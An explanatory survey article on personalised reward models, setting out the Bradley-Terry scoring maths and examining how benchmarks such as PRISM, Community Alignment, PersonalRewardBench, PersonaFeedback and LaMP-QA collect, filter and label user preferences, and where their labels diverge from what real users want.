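# Persona-annotated preference benchmarks for personalised reward models, and how well they capture what users prefer

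## Personalised reward models and the data they learn from

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much people would like the answer. Developers of AI assistants use reward models in place of human judges, who could never read every answer an assistant writes during training. An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score whoever asked for it, while a personalised reward model also takes the user into account, so the same running tips can score high for one person and low for another. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) notes that in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated AI answers in their own conversations, one response can earn 85 points from one user and 40 from another.

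Researchers train and test personalised reward models on records that link a choice between answers to a user or to a persona, which is a written description of a real or invented person (age, job, habits, tastes). A benchmark is a set of these records that researchers keep out of training. They usually report accuracy, the share of cases in which the model gives the chosen answer the higher score; random guessing would achieve 50%. A dataset can attach a user to every record without including any judgements made by those users.

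### From a choice to a score

The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The usual rule for turning pairs into scores comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, starts from the assumption that every item has some hidden strength p, and that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, gives the form that reward models use:

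P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that a judge prefers A. The chance rises to 73% if A's score is 1 higher and to 88% if it is 2 higher. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, because only the gap between the scores matters.

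To build the model, engineers usually take a language model and add a small output layer that returns one number. They score both answers in a pair and compute the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the chosen answer is ahead by 2, the loss is 0.13, and if it is behind by 2, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over the dataset. Pairs the model orders wrongly change the parameters most, while pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin have little effect.

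Developers can then use the preferences in several ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual objective as the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original language model. Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged, generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) treats this as the standard example of using a reward model only when answering a user.

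Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) derives DPO by defining an answer's reward as β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry loss. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the original model, and β is a constant. Wrong preference labels harm training with any of these methods.

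### What pooled training loses

Most developers train reward models on everyone's preferences together, without identifying who gave which. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. Several annotators compare the answers, and the developers then take a majority vote or merge the rankings, which removes the annotators' identities from the data.

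Suppose that 100 users each compare answers A and B once, and 60 choose A. If the developers train on all 100 votes, the total loss is −60 log σ(d) − 40 log σ(−d), where d is A's reward minus B's. The loss is smallest when σ(d) = 0.6, which gives d = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. The average loss is then 0.673, only slightly below the 0.693 of a model that scores both answers equally. Accuracy cannot exceed 60%, because a model that ranks A first agrees with 60 users and one that ranks B first agrees with 40. Taking a majority vote before training makes the problem worse, because it deletes the 40 votes for B, and the loss then keeps falling as d grows past 0.41.

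The fitted gap is also ambiguous, because it could come either from 60 people who firmly want A and 40 who firmly want B, or from 100 people who all lean slightly towards A and would pick it six times out of ten. Personalisation would help the divided group a great deal and the lukewarm group not at all. Halpern and colleagues survey proofs that one comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly split one, but that two per person can, under mild conditions. If everyone is asked twice, 60 people in the divided group choose A both times and 40 choose B both times, while about 48 people in the lukewarm group choose A once and B once. An analyst can count those 48 only if the data show which votes came from the same person.

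Real reward models may not produce the modest score gap that the formula predicts for pairs that divide annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the gaps on these pairs were similar to those on pairs that annotators agreed about, even in models trained on every annotator's label. A developer who looks only at the scores could easily mistake a contested answer for a popular one.

With more than two answers, pooling can favour one that nobody likes best. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training on mixed preferences ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. Suppose 60 of 100 users rank four answers A, C, D, B, from best to worst, and the other 40 rank them B, C, D, A. Answer A beats each rival with 60% of the users, so its average is 60%. Answer C beats A with 40%, B with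 60% and D with everyone, for an average of 67%. The pooled model therefore gives C the highest reward, although every user ranks another answer first. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that Borda count rewards bland options over distinctive ones.

How much a personalised reward model can help depends on how much people disagree. Dong and colleagues took the five most active annotators from a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts and found that the majority vote matched each one's choices 81% to 87% of the time. On data like that, a personalised model can improve only a little on the majority vote.

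### Adding the user

The personalised version gives the reward function one more input. It becomes r(u, x, y), the score of answer y to prompt x for user u, and the Bradley-Terry formula keeps its shape:

P(user u prefers A to B) = σ(r(u, x, A) − r(u, x, B))

In the 60/40 example, the gap can now be positive for 60 users and negative for the other 40, so accuracy could in principle reach 100%. But Dong and colleagues argue from survey research that people probably agree with their own earlier choices at most 90% of the time, which limits how accurately any model can predict them. Also, since only gaps within one user's scores affect the loss, a score of 3 for one user and 1 for another does not mean that the first user likes the answer more.

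Each training record now needs a user, a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The user can be represented by an identifier, which lets a model learn from that person's other choices. The record can also use a description or a user profile, which is any information a system holds about a real user, such as survey answers, past messages or a summary of these. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which brought PRISM's participants back to try personalised models, uses both an identifier and text about the person.

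### Whose judgement the label records

The four-part record has no field for the source of the "chosen" label. The label may come from the user, an annotator who has read a persona, a rubric (a list of points the user wants an answer to cover), or a simulated user (a language model or scoring rule that supplies preferences in place of a person).

A test item from *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that human annotators labelled on behalf of personas, shows the difference. The prompt is "How to stay healthy amidst a busy schedule?" Answer A, which the benchmark marks as chosen, tells the user to keep up the 5:30 a.m. interval training, plan around data from an Apple Watch, have the usual cold brew coffee with a light meal, and spend weekends on tapas and hiking. Answer B suggests a morning run to a good café near the hotel, healthier snacks in the airport lounge,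 and stretching or meditation in spare minutes.

Suppose a real person fits the persona and asks the question herself. **Her own choice** might well be B, because she already trains at 5:30 and doesn't need advice about that, but struggles with airport food every week. The record would then hold her identifier, the prompt, B as chosen and A as rejected. This is direct but limited evidence of what she prefers. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* that one choice does not reveal its reason. She may have liked the advice, or only how it was presented. She might also choose differently next month, or pick an answer that flatters her over one that would do her more good.

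**A third-party annotator** reads the persona, sees the early training and the cold brew, and picks the answer that seems to fit. The record contains the persona, the prompt, A as chosen and B as rejected. Tao and colleagues told their annotators to simulate the user and look for helpful answers that drew on several fields of the profile. These instructions favour A, which mentions the workout, the watch and the coffee. A real user might find these details useless or slightly creepy. Agreement among annotators doesn't show that a real user would prefer A, because they can all share the same picture of a busy professional. If the persona is invented, there is no real user to correct them. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements are partly subjective and that the personas may simplify real people.

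**A rubric** can decide which answer counts as preferred without a person choosing between them. For this user, it might list exercise that fits between meetings and ways to eat well on the road. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, had a language model write one answer using the user's rubric, labelled "chosen", and another that deliberately avoided it, labelled "rejected". Human checkers then rated how well each answer met the rubric. The chosen answers averaged more than 4.8 out of 5 and the rejected ones about 1.5, so the method produces the intended contrast. However, the user may not prefer the answer that covers her rubric best, since she may want one good tip in a friendly tone instead of full coverage. The contrast is also starker than in most real choices. Answers A and B each cover some of what she needs, and a rubric could easily give them the same score.

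**A simulated user** can be a formula. In *PersonalLLM* (2024), each invented user is a set of weights over existing reward models, and the user's score for an answer is the weighted sum of those models' scores. Suppose one reward model gives A 2 points and B 1, while another gives A 1 point and B 3. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 scores A at 1.8 and B at 1.4, so the record marks A as chosen. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the scores are 1.4 and 2.2, so B is chosen. The calculation uses no details about the user's life, and the same user always prefers the same answer. If every underlying reward model scores A above B, no user with positive weights can prefer B, however many users the researchers generate.

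*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests its method partly on PersonalLLM's weighted users and partly on users who follow an even simpler rule, always preferring the answer rated higher for one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. A language model playing a described person is more realistic, but Kirk and colleagues found that GPT-4o in that role agreed with people's individual judgements far less than those people agreed with themselves.

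High accuracy on any of these labels shows that a model can predict that label, which amounts to predicting the user only when the label is the user's own choice.

### Why anonymous votes are not enough

Researchers use rubrics and formulas, even though comparisons by real people are plentiful, because most public collections do not record who made each choice. PyTorch's *torchtune.datasets.hh rlhf helpful dataset*, the documentation for a tool that loads part of a widely used set from the AI company Anthropic, lists two expected columns, "chosen" and "rejected". With nothing to link rows from the same person, a researcher cannot train a model on someone's first five choices and test it on the sixth, or tell whether people hold opposing preferences or only weak ones.

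User IDs help only if the same people return often enough. On Chatbot Arena, a website, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. LMSYS (2023), the group behind the site, released 33,000 conversations with anonymised user IDs. Ryan and colleagues count 13,383 users among them, or roughly two and a half conversations each. They kept users with at least five preference pairs, then dropped questions with little scope for personalisation and pairs on which AI judges largely agreed. That left 131 users, about 1% of the total, with a median of seven pairs each. Even so, *EpiPersona* (2026) lists Chatbot Arena and PRISM among the few public datasets with several choices per person.

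## Datasets in which people rate answers for themselves

The most direct evidence of what users prefer comes from their own judgements of answers to prompts they wrote. Researchers designed two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, to collect such judgements and study how people differ. PersonalRewardBench is a test set that Ryan and colleagues selected from PRISM and Chatbot Arena. All three record real users' choices, but those choices depend heavily on what the users asked and which answers they saw.

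### PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) draws on 1,500 people recruited in late 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. The UK and the US each supplied about 300 people, and the researchers matched each group to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. The rest came mostly from 33 smaller studies, each covering one country.

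Participants began with a survey. They gave their age, gender, religion, education and employment status, and described their values in their own words. They also wrote a short statement of how an AI should behave, as if they were instructing it, including anything they did not want to see. They then used sliders to show how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. These answers make up the user profile. The importance people gave a quality in the survey correlated only weakly with the importance they gave it when explaining a particular choice. Kirk and colleagues think the design of the task may partly explain this.

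After the survey, 104 people dropped out. The other 1,396 talked to AI models, and the researchers asked each of them for six conversations: two on any topic, two on something that mattered to them or reflected their values, and two on something controversial in their community. The participant wrote the opening prompt. The software sent it to four models, picked at random from 21, and showed the answers without naming the models. If a model failed or took more than 30 seconds, the participant saw fewer than four answers.

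Participants rated each answer on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but kept the number hidden, so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation alone. At every later turn it produced two answers to the participant's message, and the participant rated both. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns, and the whole task took about 70 minutes.

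The result was 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, or about 49 ratings per person. An invented example shows how one conversation looks in the data:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| User | An identifier that links to the survey profile |
| Conversation type | Controversy |
| Opening prompt | "Should my city ban cars from the centre?" |
| Opening answers | Four texts from four models, with scores of 82, 74, 50 and 31 |
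| Chosen answer | The one with 82 |
| Second turn | A new message from the user and two answers from the winning model, with scores of 80 and 77 |

To train a reward model on these ratings, a researcher has to turn them into preference pairs. The four ratings from the opening turn give six pairs, and the second turn gives one more. Ryan and colleagues form every pair and drop those with scores less than 10% apart, reasoning that the user barely distinguished the answers. In this example, that removes two pairs, 82 against 74 and 80 against 77, leaving five from the opening turn and none from the second.

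The five pairs are not independent, because the answer scored 31 is the rejected one in three of them. A single careless movement of the slider could corrupt all three. Later turns account for more than half of all PRISM ratings, but each is less informative because its two answers come from the same model, resemble each other more and receive closer scores.

### Community Alignment

A user can choose only between the answers on the screen. If a grieving user wants an answer that addresses her faith, and all four answers are secular, her choice reveals nothing about that preference. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025) found that the available answers often don't include the kind a user wants.

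The researchers first surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday prompts, participants chose between answers selected to express different values, such as secular versus traditional values, or self-expression versus economic and physical security. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, the models' answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, a combination that matched only 41% of the human preference scores. Even when a model wrote four answers independently, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time, averaged across models.

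To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write all four answers together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. They call this method negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

They then tested whether the change mattered for training. They had GPT-4o label which answer to each of PRISM's prompts better expressed a given value, and fine-tuned models on the labels. Models trained on PRISM's original answers expressed the value better than their untuned versions in only about half of comparisons, so the training had barely moved them towards it. Models trained on the more varied answers did so in around 70% to 90%. Because GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the results, the experiment doesn't show what PRISM's participants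 prefer. But it does show that a training method can fail to learn a preference because the answers are too similar for a choice between them to express it.

Zhang and colleagues used this approach to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 choices by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the choices are in languages other than English. Annotators picked the best of four answers and continued the conversation for two to four turns. In the opening turn, three of the answers came from the new method and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama, Meta's family of open models. For 44% of choices, the annotator also wrote down the reason, which can't be read from the choice alone.

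Each record holds an annotator, a prompt, four answers, one pick and sometimes an explanation. A pick gives three preference pairs, which match the chosen answer against each of the other three. Unlike PRISM's ratings, it does not rank those three or show how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen answer. But there is much more data per person. The median annotator made 67 choices across 26 conversations, compared with 19 rated turns across six in PRISM.

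Some opening prompts came from the annotators and others from a fixed list, and at least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of the prompts. Researchers can use the disagreement among these people to calculate the highest accuracy that a pooled model could reach on those prompts. A model can exceed that accuracy only by using information about the user, because the prompt and the answers are identical.

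The disadvantage is that the answers in Community Alignment differ more than they would in ordinary use. A model might do well on the dataset by learning who prefers a religious answer to a secular one, which is of little use to an assistant that only drafts secular answers. The instruction was also to produce answers that differ in values, so the dataset is probably better suited to studying those differences than to finding out who likes short answers or dry humour.

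### How Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench

Most comparisons in PRISM and Chatbot Arena are of little use for testing personalisation. Many visitors to Chatbot Arena ask factual questions or set puzzles to test the models, and sometimes one of the two answers is nonsense. Ryan and colleagues removed such cases in three steps.

The first filter kept only users with at least five preference pairs, which left some choices to learn from and others to predict. Next, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini judge whether reasonable people could disagree about which answer was better. A request to sort seven numbers failed this test. On a small set of examples, GPT-4o-mini's judgments matched the researchers' own labels 83% of the time. Finally, they asked five language models to predict the user's choice, showing each model the answers in both orders, and discarded pairs on which all five agreed.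 This was meant to remove choices that were too obvious, as well as mistaken or mischievous ones.

| Stage | Chatbot Arena: pairs (users) | PRISM: pairs (users) |
|---|---|---|
| Users with at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Questions open to disagreement | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Pairs that divide the AI judges | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

The paper also gives 723 as the final number of PRISM users. Half of the benchmark's users are for testing. For each of them, the first 50% of conversations in time order show a model what the user likes, the next 20% are for checking and adjustment, and the last 30% supply the test pairs. The median Chatbot Arena user has only seven pairs, which leaves about two to predict. With 89 test users from that source, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly four to six percentage points either side of a score.

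Selecting pairs for disagreement lowers a reward model's measured accuracy even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model gets 95% right on 60 easy pairs and 55% on 40 hard ones. Its accuracy over all 100 is 79%, but falls to 55% if a researcher removes the easy pairs. A score on PersonalRewardBench is therefore not comparable with one on ordinary user traffic, and a low score does not mean that the model would usually fail its users.

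The last filter also lowers some models' scores more than others'. Llama 3.3 70B was one of the five judges used to decide which pairs to keep. When Ryan and colleagues later tested the same model on the benchmark without any information about the user, it scored 57% on Chatbot Arena and 54% on PRISM. These scores are low partly because the filter had already removed the pairs that all five judges got right. Any improvement over this baseline is therefore measured from an artificially low score.

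Disagreement among AI judges is also an imperfect sign that a pair reflects personal taste. Judges can split because two answers are almost equally good, in which case the user's own choice may have been nearly random. They can also agree on questions where people differ, because language models have similar tastes. For example, this stage removed a prompt asking for films like the video game Factorio, even though the right answer seems to depend on who is asking.

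Even after this filtering, a model can predict many of the choices without knowing the user. Ryan and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on pooled data from the same sources. Depending on its size, it scored between 68% and 71% on Chatbot Arena and between 62% and 64% on PRISM, beating all three existing personalised reward models in the comparison. The pooled model had an advantage because it could train on the unfiltered data. Still, users clearly often prefer the same answer even in "personalisable" pairs, so a personalised model's accuracy should be compared with that of a good pooled model rather than with chance (50%).

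### Taste and topic

In PRISM and Chatbot Arena, users choose their own prompts. That makes the data realistic, but makes it hard to separate what a person likes from what they talk about.

When people rate answers to their own questions, differences in their choices may reflect the topics they ask about rather than their personal tastes. For example, Ana might ask about abortion and elections and pick answers that set out both sides, while Ben asks about recipes and holidays and picks answers with one firm recommendation. Ana may like balance and Ben decisiveness, or almost everyone may like balance on abortion and a firm recommendation on recipes. The two explanations predict different choices only when Ana asks for a recipe or Ben asks about an election.

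Because people ask about different topics, the results can mislead researchers in two ways. A personalised model may appear to have learned a user's taste when it has only learned what people want from political answers, and its advantage could then vanish when the user changes the subject. A pooled model can look better than it would if everyone asked about the same range of topics, because the prompt already hints at the kind of person asking. In the follow-up study, PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues note that their own pooled model can learn preferences that go with certain types of prompt, and so produce some of the effect of personalisation without any information about the user.

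PRISM limits the problem by asking each participant to hold two conversations of each type. Demographic groups also overlap a good deal in what they discuss. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and found that older people asked more about travel and elections, and that people in almost every other region asked less about abortion than Americans did. But demographics and conversation type together explained, on average, only about 3% of the variation in whether a prompt fell under a given topic, and at most 11%.

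Each of the 158 PRISM conversations about abortion came from a different person, so an analyst can compare those people with one another but cannot check whether any of them would want the same sort of answer in a second conversation on the subject. The best evidence comes from people who happened to ask the same question. For example, fourteen participants, half of them religious and half not, asked whether God exists. Such groups are small, and their members chose the question themselves. Community Alignment's shared prompts are a better solution because the researchers decided who would see the same question.

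A fair test of personalisation would train a model on a user's choices on some topics and have it predict her choices on others. PRISM has only about six conversations per person, which leaves little room for this, and extra preference pairs mostly come from longer conversations about the same thing. Ryan and colleagues tested a method that infers a persona from a user's past choices. On Chatbot Arena, its accuracy rose by about 0.8 percentage points with each additional pair from the user's history, but PRISM showed no similar trend. They suspect that the lack of new topics in PRISM's extra pairs explains the difference. They note that a company could draw on hundreds of conversations per user, while academic researchers have no real dataset on that scale.

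### How much to trust a single rating

Two models in PRISM sometimes gave a participant identical answers, so any difference between the two scores must be noise. Kirk and colleagues found 44 such cases, with a median difference of 1 point and a mean of 5.8. They therefore suggest treating ratings within 5 to 10 points of each other as a tie.

They also found 40 cases in which different people had rated the same answer to the same prompt. The highest and lowest scores in each case were 35 points apart on average. Eight people who typed "hello" and got the same one-line greeting gave it scores ranging from 21 to 100. When one model answered "Does God exist?" with just "yes", three people scored the answer 71, 17 and 17.

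The contrast between 6 points and 35 suggests that people differ, but it exaggerates how much. Some people are harsher raters than others, which widens the gap without affecting preference pairs. Also, many of the repeated prompts were greetings, which reveal little about anyone's taste in answers. The 6-point figure probably understates the noise in a user's preferences, because it mostly reflects how precisely someone can place two sliders on the same screen. PRISM participants were not asked to repeat their judgements on another day.

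### Who took part, and what they read

PRISM's participants were all recruited through one website, comfortable in English and paid by the hour. The sample leans towards white, educated and Western people, partly because of the large groups from the UK and the US. Community Alignment covers more languages, but its annotators were also paid and recruited through a data-labelling platform. In PRISM, 61% of conversations took place under instructions to discuss values or controversy. This is useful for finding disagreement, but it gives weaker evidence of what someone prefers when they want help with a spreadsheet and will have to use the answer.

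The answers are now dated. Kirk and colleagues picked the 21 models in October 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 alongside much weaker systems. Some of the participants' preferences were about failures that any user would dislike. In 9% of conversations, at least one model refused to engage, and in those cases participants chose an answer that was not a refusal 73% of the time. A reward model can predict such choices correctly without learning anything about the individual.

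The researchers also told every model to keep its answers to around 50 words, to limit how much participants had to read and to stop length from dominating their choices. Even so, longer answers scored higher, by about 2.7 points per extra 100 characters after controlling for features such as formatting and refusals. No participant got to rate a full-page answer, so a reward model trained only on PRISM has no direct evidence about who would want the long, detailed answers that current assistants can write.

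## Benchmarks labelled by people other than the user

Researchers who use PRISM or Community Alignment cannot easily go back to the participants with a new question or a longer answer. To test these, they can instead describe who the user is or what she needs, generate as many answers as they like, and pay annotators to decide which answer suits her. This gives thousands of clearly labelled cases, but nobody knows whether the user would agree with the labels.

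Tao and colleagues invented the users in PersonaFeedback. Ma and colleagues built Personalized RewardBench from questions that real people had posted online, but those people never saw the benchmark's answers.

### How Tao and colleagues built PersonaFeedback

Tao and colleagues began with profiles of 20 real people, covering demographics, personality type, occupation and relationships. They made 1,700 personas by recombining these elements and adding habits, such as what the person eats, buys and watches. Annotators screened out any that seemed idealised, stereotyped or self-contradictory. The researchers then chose 200 by hand for the benchmark and kept 1,500 for training reward models.

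A little over half of the test cases use questions written for one persona. A language model picked online posts and reviews that the persona might like, inferred some of the persona's traits from a sample of these, and wrote a question that such a person might ask an AI assistant. Annotators removed unnatural questions, such as "How can gardening knowledge be used to optimize software architecture?" The remaining cases draw on 1,600 open-ended questions from a Chinese collection of ChatGPT conversations. The researchers matched these questions to personas with a suitable job or personality. Real people wrote them, but not the people in the personas.

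For each question, the researchers generated three answers: one from the persona's main traits and relevant preferences, one from a profile with 80% of its contents hidden at random, and one from the question alone. Nine annotators chose the answer that best fitted the persona and was most helpful, and the majority's choice was labelled correct. The easy tier pairs this answer with one that is more generic or does not fit the persona.

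For the other two tiers, four models rewrote the chosen answers to make a pool of close variants, and the nine annotators judged random pairs from the pool. The researchers sorted these pairs by how much the annotators agreed, as measured by Fleiss's kappa.

| Tier | What the annotators compared | Agreement required | Persona-specific cases | General cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The preferred answer and a generic or ill-fitting one | Majority | 1,108 | 1,510 |
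| Medium | Two close variants | Kappa above 0.6 | 1,667 | 1,321 |
| Hard | Two close variants | Kappa above 0.4, up to 0.6 | 1,682 | 1,010 |

That makes 8,298 cases. For some variants, the researchers told the model to make an answer worse by making it less personal or less helpful, for example with vague or irrelevant advice. Some pairs therefore probably contain an answer that would suit nobody, and a reward model can choose correctly in those pairs without reading the persona.

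The annotators rejected some answers that included personal details. One referred to the user by name in the third person, and another told someone looking for an action film that they would soon be filling three pages with ideas for upgrading their bike.

### Scores on PersonaFeedback

Tao and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may well do better. GPT-4.1 scored highest, with 80.0% over all cases, and the best reward model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, scored 79.0%. No model exceeded 72% on the hard tier for either type of question. Accuracy was higher when the models could read the persona. Giving them posts and reviews that the persona supposedly liked, instead of the description, hardly helped.

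The researchers also used another reward model, QRM, to rate the answers on five general qualities, and counted how often the chosen answer rated higher on each. The table compares two of these ratings with the best models on the persona-specific questions.

| What picks the answer | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 76.5% | 69.1% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 85.2% | 75.9% | 70.2% |
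| QRM's helpfulness rating | 78% | 71% | 65% |
| QRM's verbosity rating | 84% | 70% | 61% |

On the easy tier, picking the wordier answer works almost as well as the best reward model, probably because one answer draws on the persona and the other often doesn't, so the first contains more detail. A reward model could therefore score well on this tier by learning to prefer long answers for every user. Verbosity helps less in the other tiers, where the models rewriting the answers were instructed to keep the word count the same. The small reward models that Tao and colleagues trained to prefer persona-based answers to generic ones also did much better on the easy tier than on the hard one.

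Tao and colleagues argue that personalisation is distinct from the five general qualities, because none of the ratings correlates strongly with whether annotators chose an answer. However, they calculated these correlations across all answers to all questions, so differences between questions can hide differences between the two answers in a pair. Within pairs, each rating favours the chosen answer 68% to 74% of the time. A model that judges only general quality would therefore get well over halfway from guessing (50%) to the best score (80%).

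### What the agreement filter removes

Kappa measures how much annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P is the share of annotator pairs who gave the same verdict, and P_e is the share expected by chance. Tao and colleagues do not explain how they calculated kappa for a single pair of answers. This reconstruction assumes that they set P_e at 0.5 because there were two options. Nine annotators form 36 pairs. If eight choose A and one chooses B, 28 of the 36 pairs agree, so P is 0.78 and kappa is 0.56.

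| Vote | Annotator pairs who agree | Kappa | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 36 | 1.00 | Medium |
| 8–1 | 28 | 0.56 | Hard |
| 7–2 | 22 | 0.22 | Discarded |
| 6–3 | 18 | 0.00 | Discarded |
| 5–4 | 16 | −0.11 | Discarded |

Analysts usually calculate kappa over many items and estimate P_e from the votes. For a single item, that method gives −0.125 for every split vote, so it could not have sorted the pairs into tiers. The researchers might instead have calculated kappa over batches, and so could have kept some contested pairs alongside unanimous ones.

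If the reconstruction is right, eight of nine people agreed on the "hard" cases and all nine agreed on the "medium" ones. Yet the best model got only 77.5% of the persona-specific medium cases right. Perhaps the annotators shared an idea of what suits a persona that the models lacked, or perhaps the researchers calculated kappa differently.

The filter would remove most pairs that divide people. If the annotators vote independently, a pair has a 77% chance of being kept when 90% of people would choose A, a 20% chance when 70% would, and a 4% chance when people are evenly split.

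Discarding a 5–4 vote makes sense because a different set of annotators could easily reverse it, and a test needs stable labels. Little is lost if the answers were about equally good. But annotators can also disagree because the persona doesn't show which answer the user would prefer. Suppose the persona is a nurse who works nights and enjoys cooking, and she asks how to sleep better. Five annotators choose an answer that gives a strict routine, and four choose one that suggests small changes to try. Real nurses who fit the description would probably disagree too, and someone who knew one nurse's past choices might be able to predict hers. The filter removes this case and keeps those in which nearly everyone draws the same conclusion from the description.

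A high score on the medium and hard tiers therefore shows that a model interprets a persona as most readers would. This skill is useful for an assistant that knows only a few facts about someone, but the score doesn't measure the preferences that distinguish people with the same description. *CoPA*, by Su, Liu and colleagues, instead looks for cases in which an individual's choice went against the consensus, and uses them to identify six factors on which to test personalised answers.

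### How well outsiders can judge

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, asked three annotators to judge answers for users whose real chatbot conversations were in a public dataset. The annotators compared a generic answer with one personalised using only facts about the user that most of them had already marked as relevant. They rated the personalised answer no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases. Even answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only slightly above neutral.

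The annotators also agreed only modestly with one another (kappa = 0.31). Zhang, Liu and August used a five-point scale and a weighted kappa, so the figure is not directly comparable with PersonaFeedback's 0.4 cut-off. Still, it suggests that people often disagree when judging for somebody else, and that a strict agreement filter would discard many of their judgements.

Annotators' instructions also affect the labels. PersonaFeedback's instructions favoured answers that draw on several parts of the persona. Zhang, Liu and August instead asked annotators which answer they preferred, and found that annotators gave almost no extra credit for openly mentioning a fact about the user, though several of the AI judges rewarded such mentions. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, a 2026 paper on how people informally test language models, six annotators compared answers to coding questions on behalf of a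 persona. The researchers told them not to judge correctness, although a real programmer would care whether the code worked.

Zhang, Liu and August conclude that the user should ideally be the judge. *BESPOKE*, a benchmark for assistants that search the web, comes closer to this because its annotators contribute their own chat and search histories and write their own questions. A direct check would collect judgements from both the user and other people on the same material. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) does this for conversational style, with ratings from the person who had the conversation and from outsiders told to judge as if they were that person.

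### LaMP-QA: rubrics from users' own posts

*LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) judges answers by criteria drawn from a real user's own post, although that user never sees the answers. The posts come from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Each has a short title, phrased as a question, and a longer text in which the asker explains the situation. The AI system being tested receives only the title. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, used the longer text to list the points that the asker wanted an answer to cover, usually about five. These points form the rubric, and the asker's earlier posts form the user profile.

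The test set has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Salemi and Zamani first removed factual questions that have the same answer for everyone, and posts that did not explain what the asker needed. Two annotators rated how well the rubrics for 100 questions matched the posts, giving an average of 4.9 out of 5. Another language model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 on every point in the rubric, and the final score is the average divided by 2.

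Salemi and Zamani argue that rubrics have an advantage over choices because a statement of the user's needs can be used to score answers she never saw. The rubric also comes from her own words, which makes it better evidence about her than an annotator's guess from a persona. They accept that the user would still be the most reliable judge, and that she may leave some needs out of her post. The rubric probably also includes little about tone or length, because few people mention these when asking strangers for help.

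In a test of the scoring method on 100 pairs of answers, human raters read the full post and chose the answer in each pair that better met the asker's needs. Rubric scores were higher for the chosen answer 73% of the time, compared with 58% when a model gave each answer a single overall score.

Salemi and Zamani also checked whether the profiles contain useful information about their owners. They gave each model either ten relevant posts from the asker's history or ten from a random user's. The table shows the average rubric score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

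| Model | No profile | Random user's profile | Asker's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 0.281 | 0.400 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.416 | 0.347 | 0.428 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.468 | 0.374 | 0.471 |

A stranger's posts clearly make answers worse. The asker's own posts help Gemma a lot but make almost no difference to GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three models. The researchers report gains of up to 39% from personalisation, but this figure includes the effect of a planner, a second model trained to predict the rubric. Some of the gain may come from the planner learning what rubrics usually contain.

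A more basic limitation is that someone asking an AI assistant for help would normally include the details that Salemi and Zamani hide. The benchmark therefore partly tests how well a model guesses the missing details, which isn't the same as knowing what a user likes once she has explained herself. A model could know a user's tastes perfectly and still fail to guess that, this time, she wants to compare two research methods. Assistants do sometimes need to guess, though, since people also type short questions without context.

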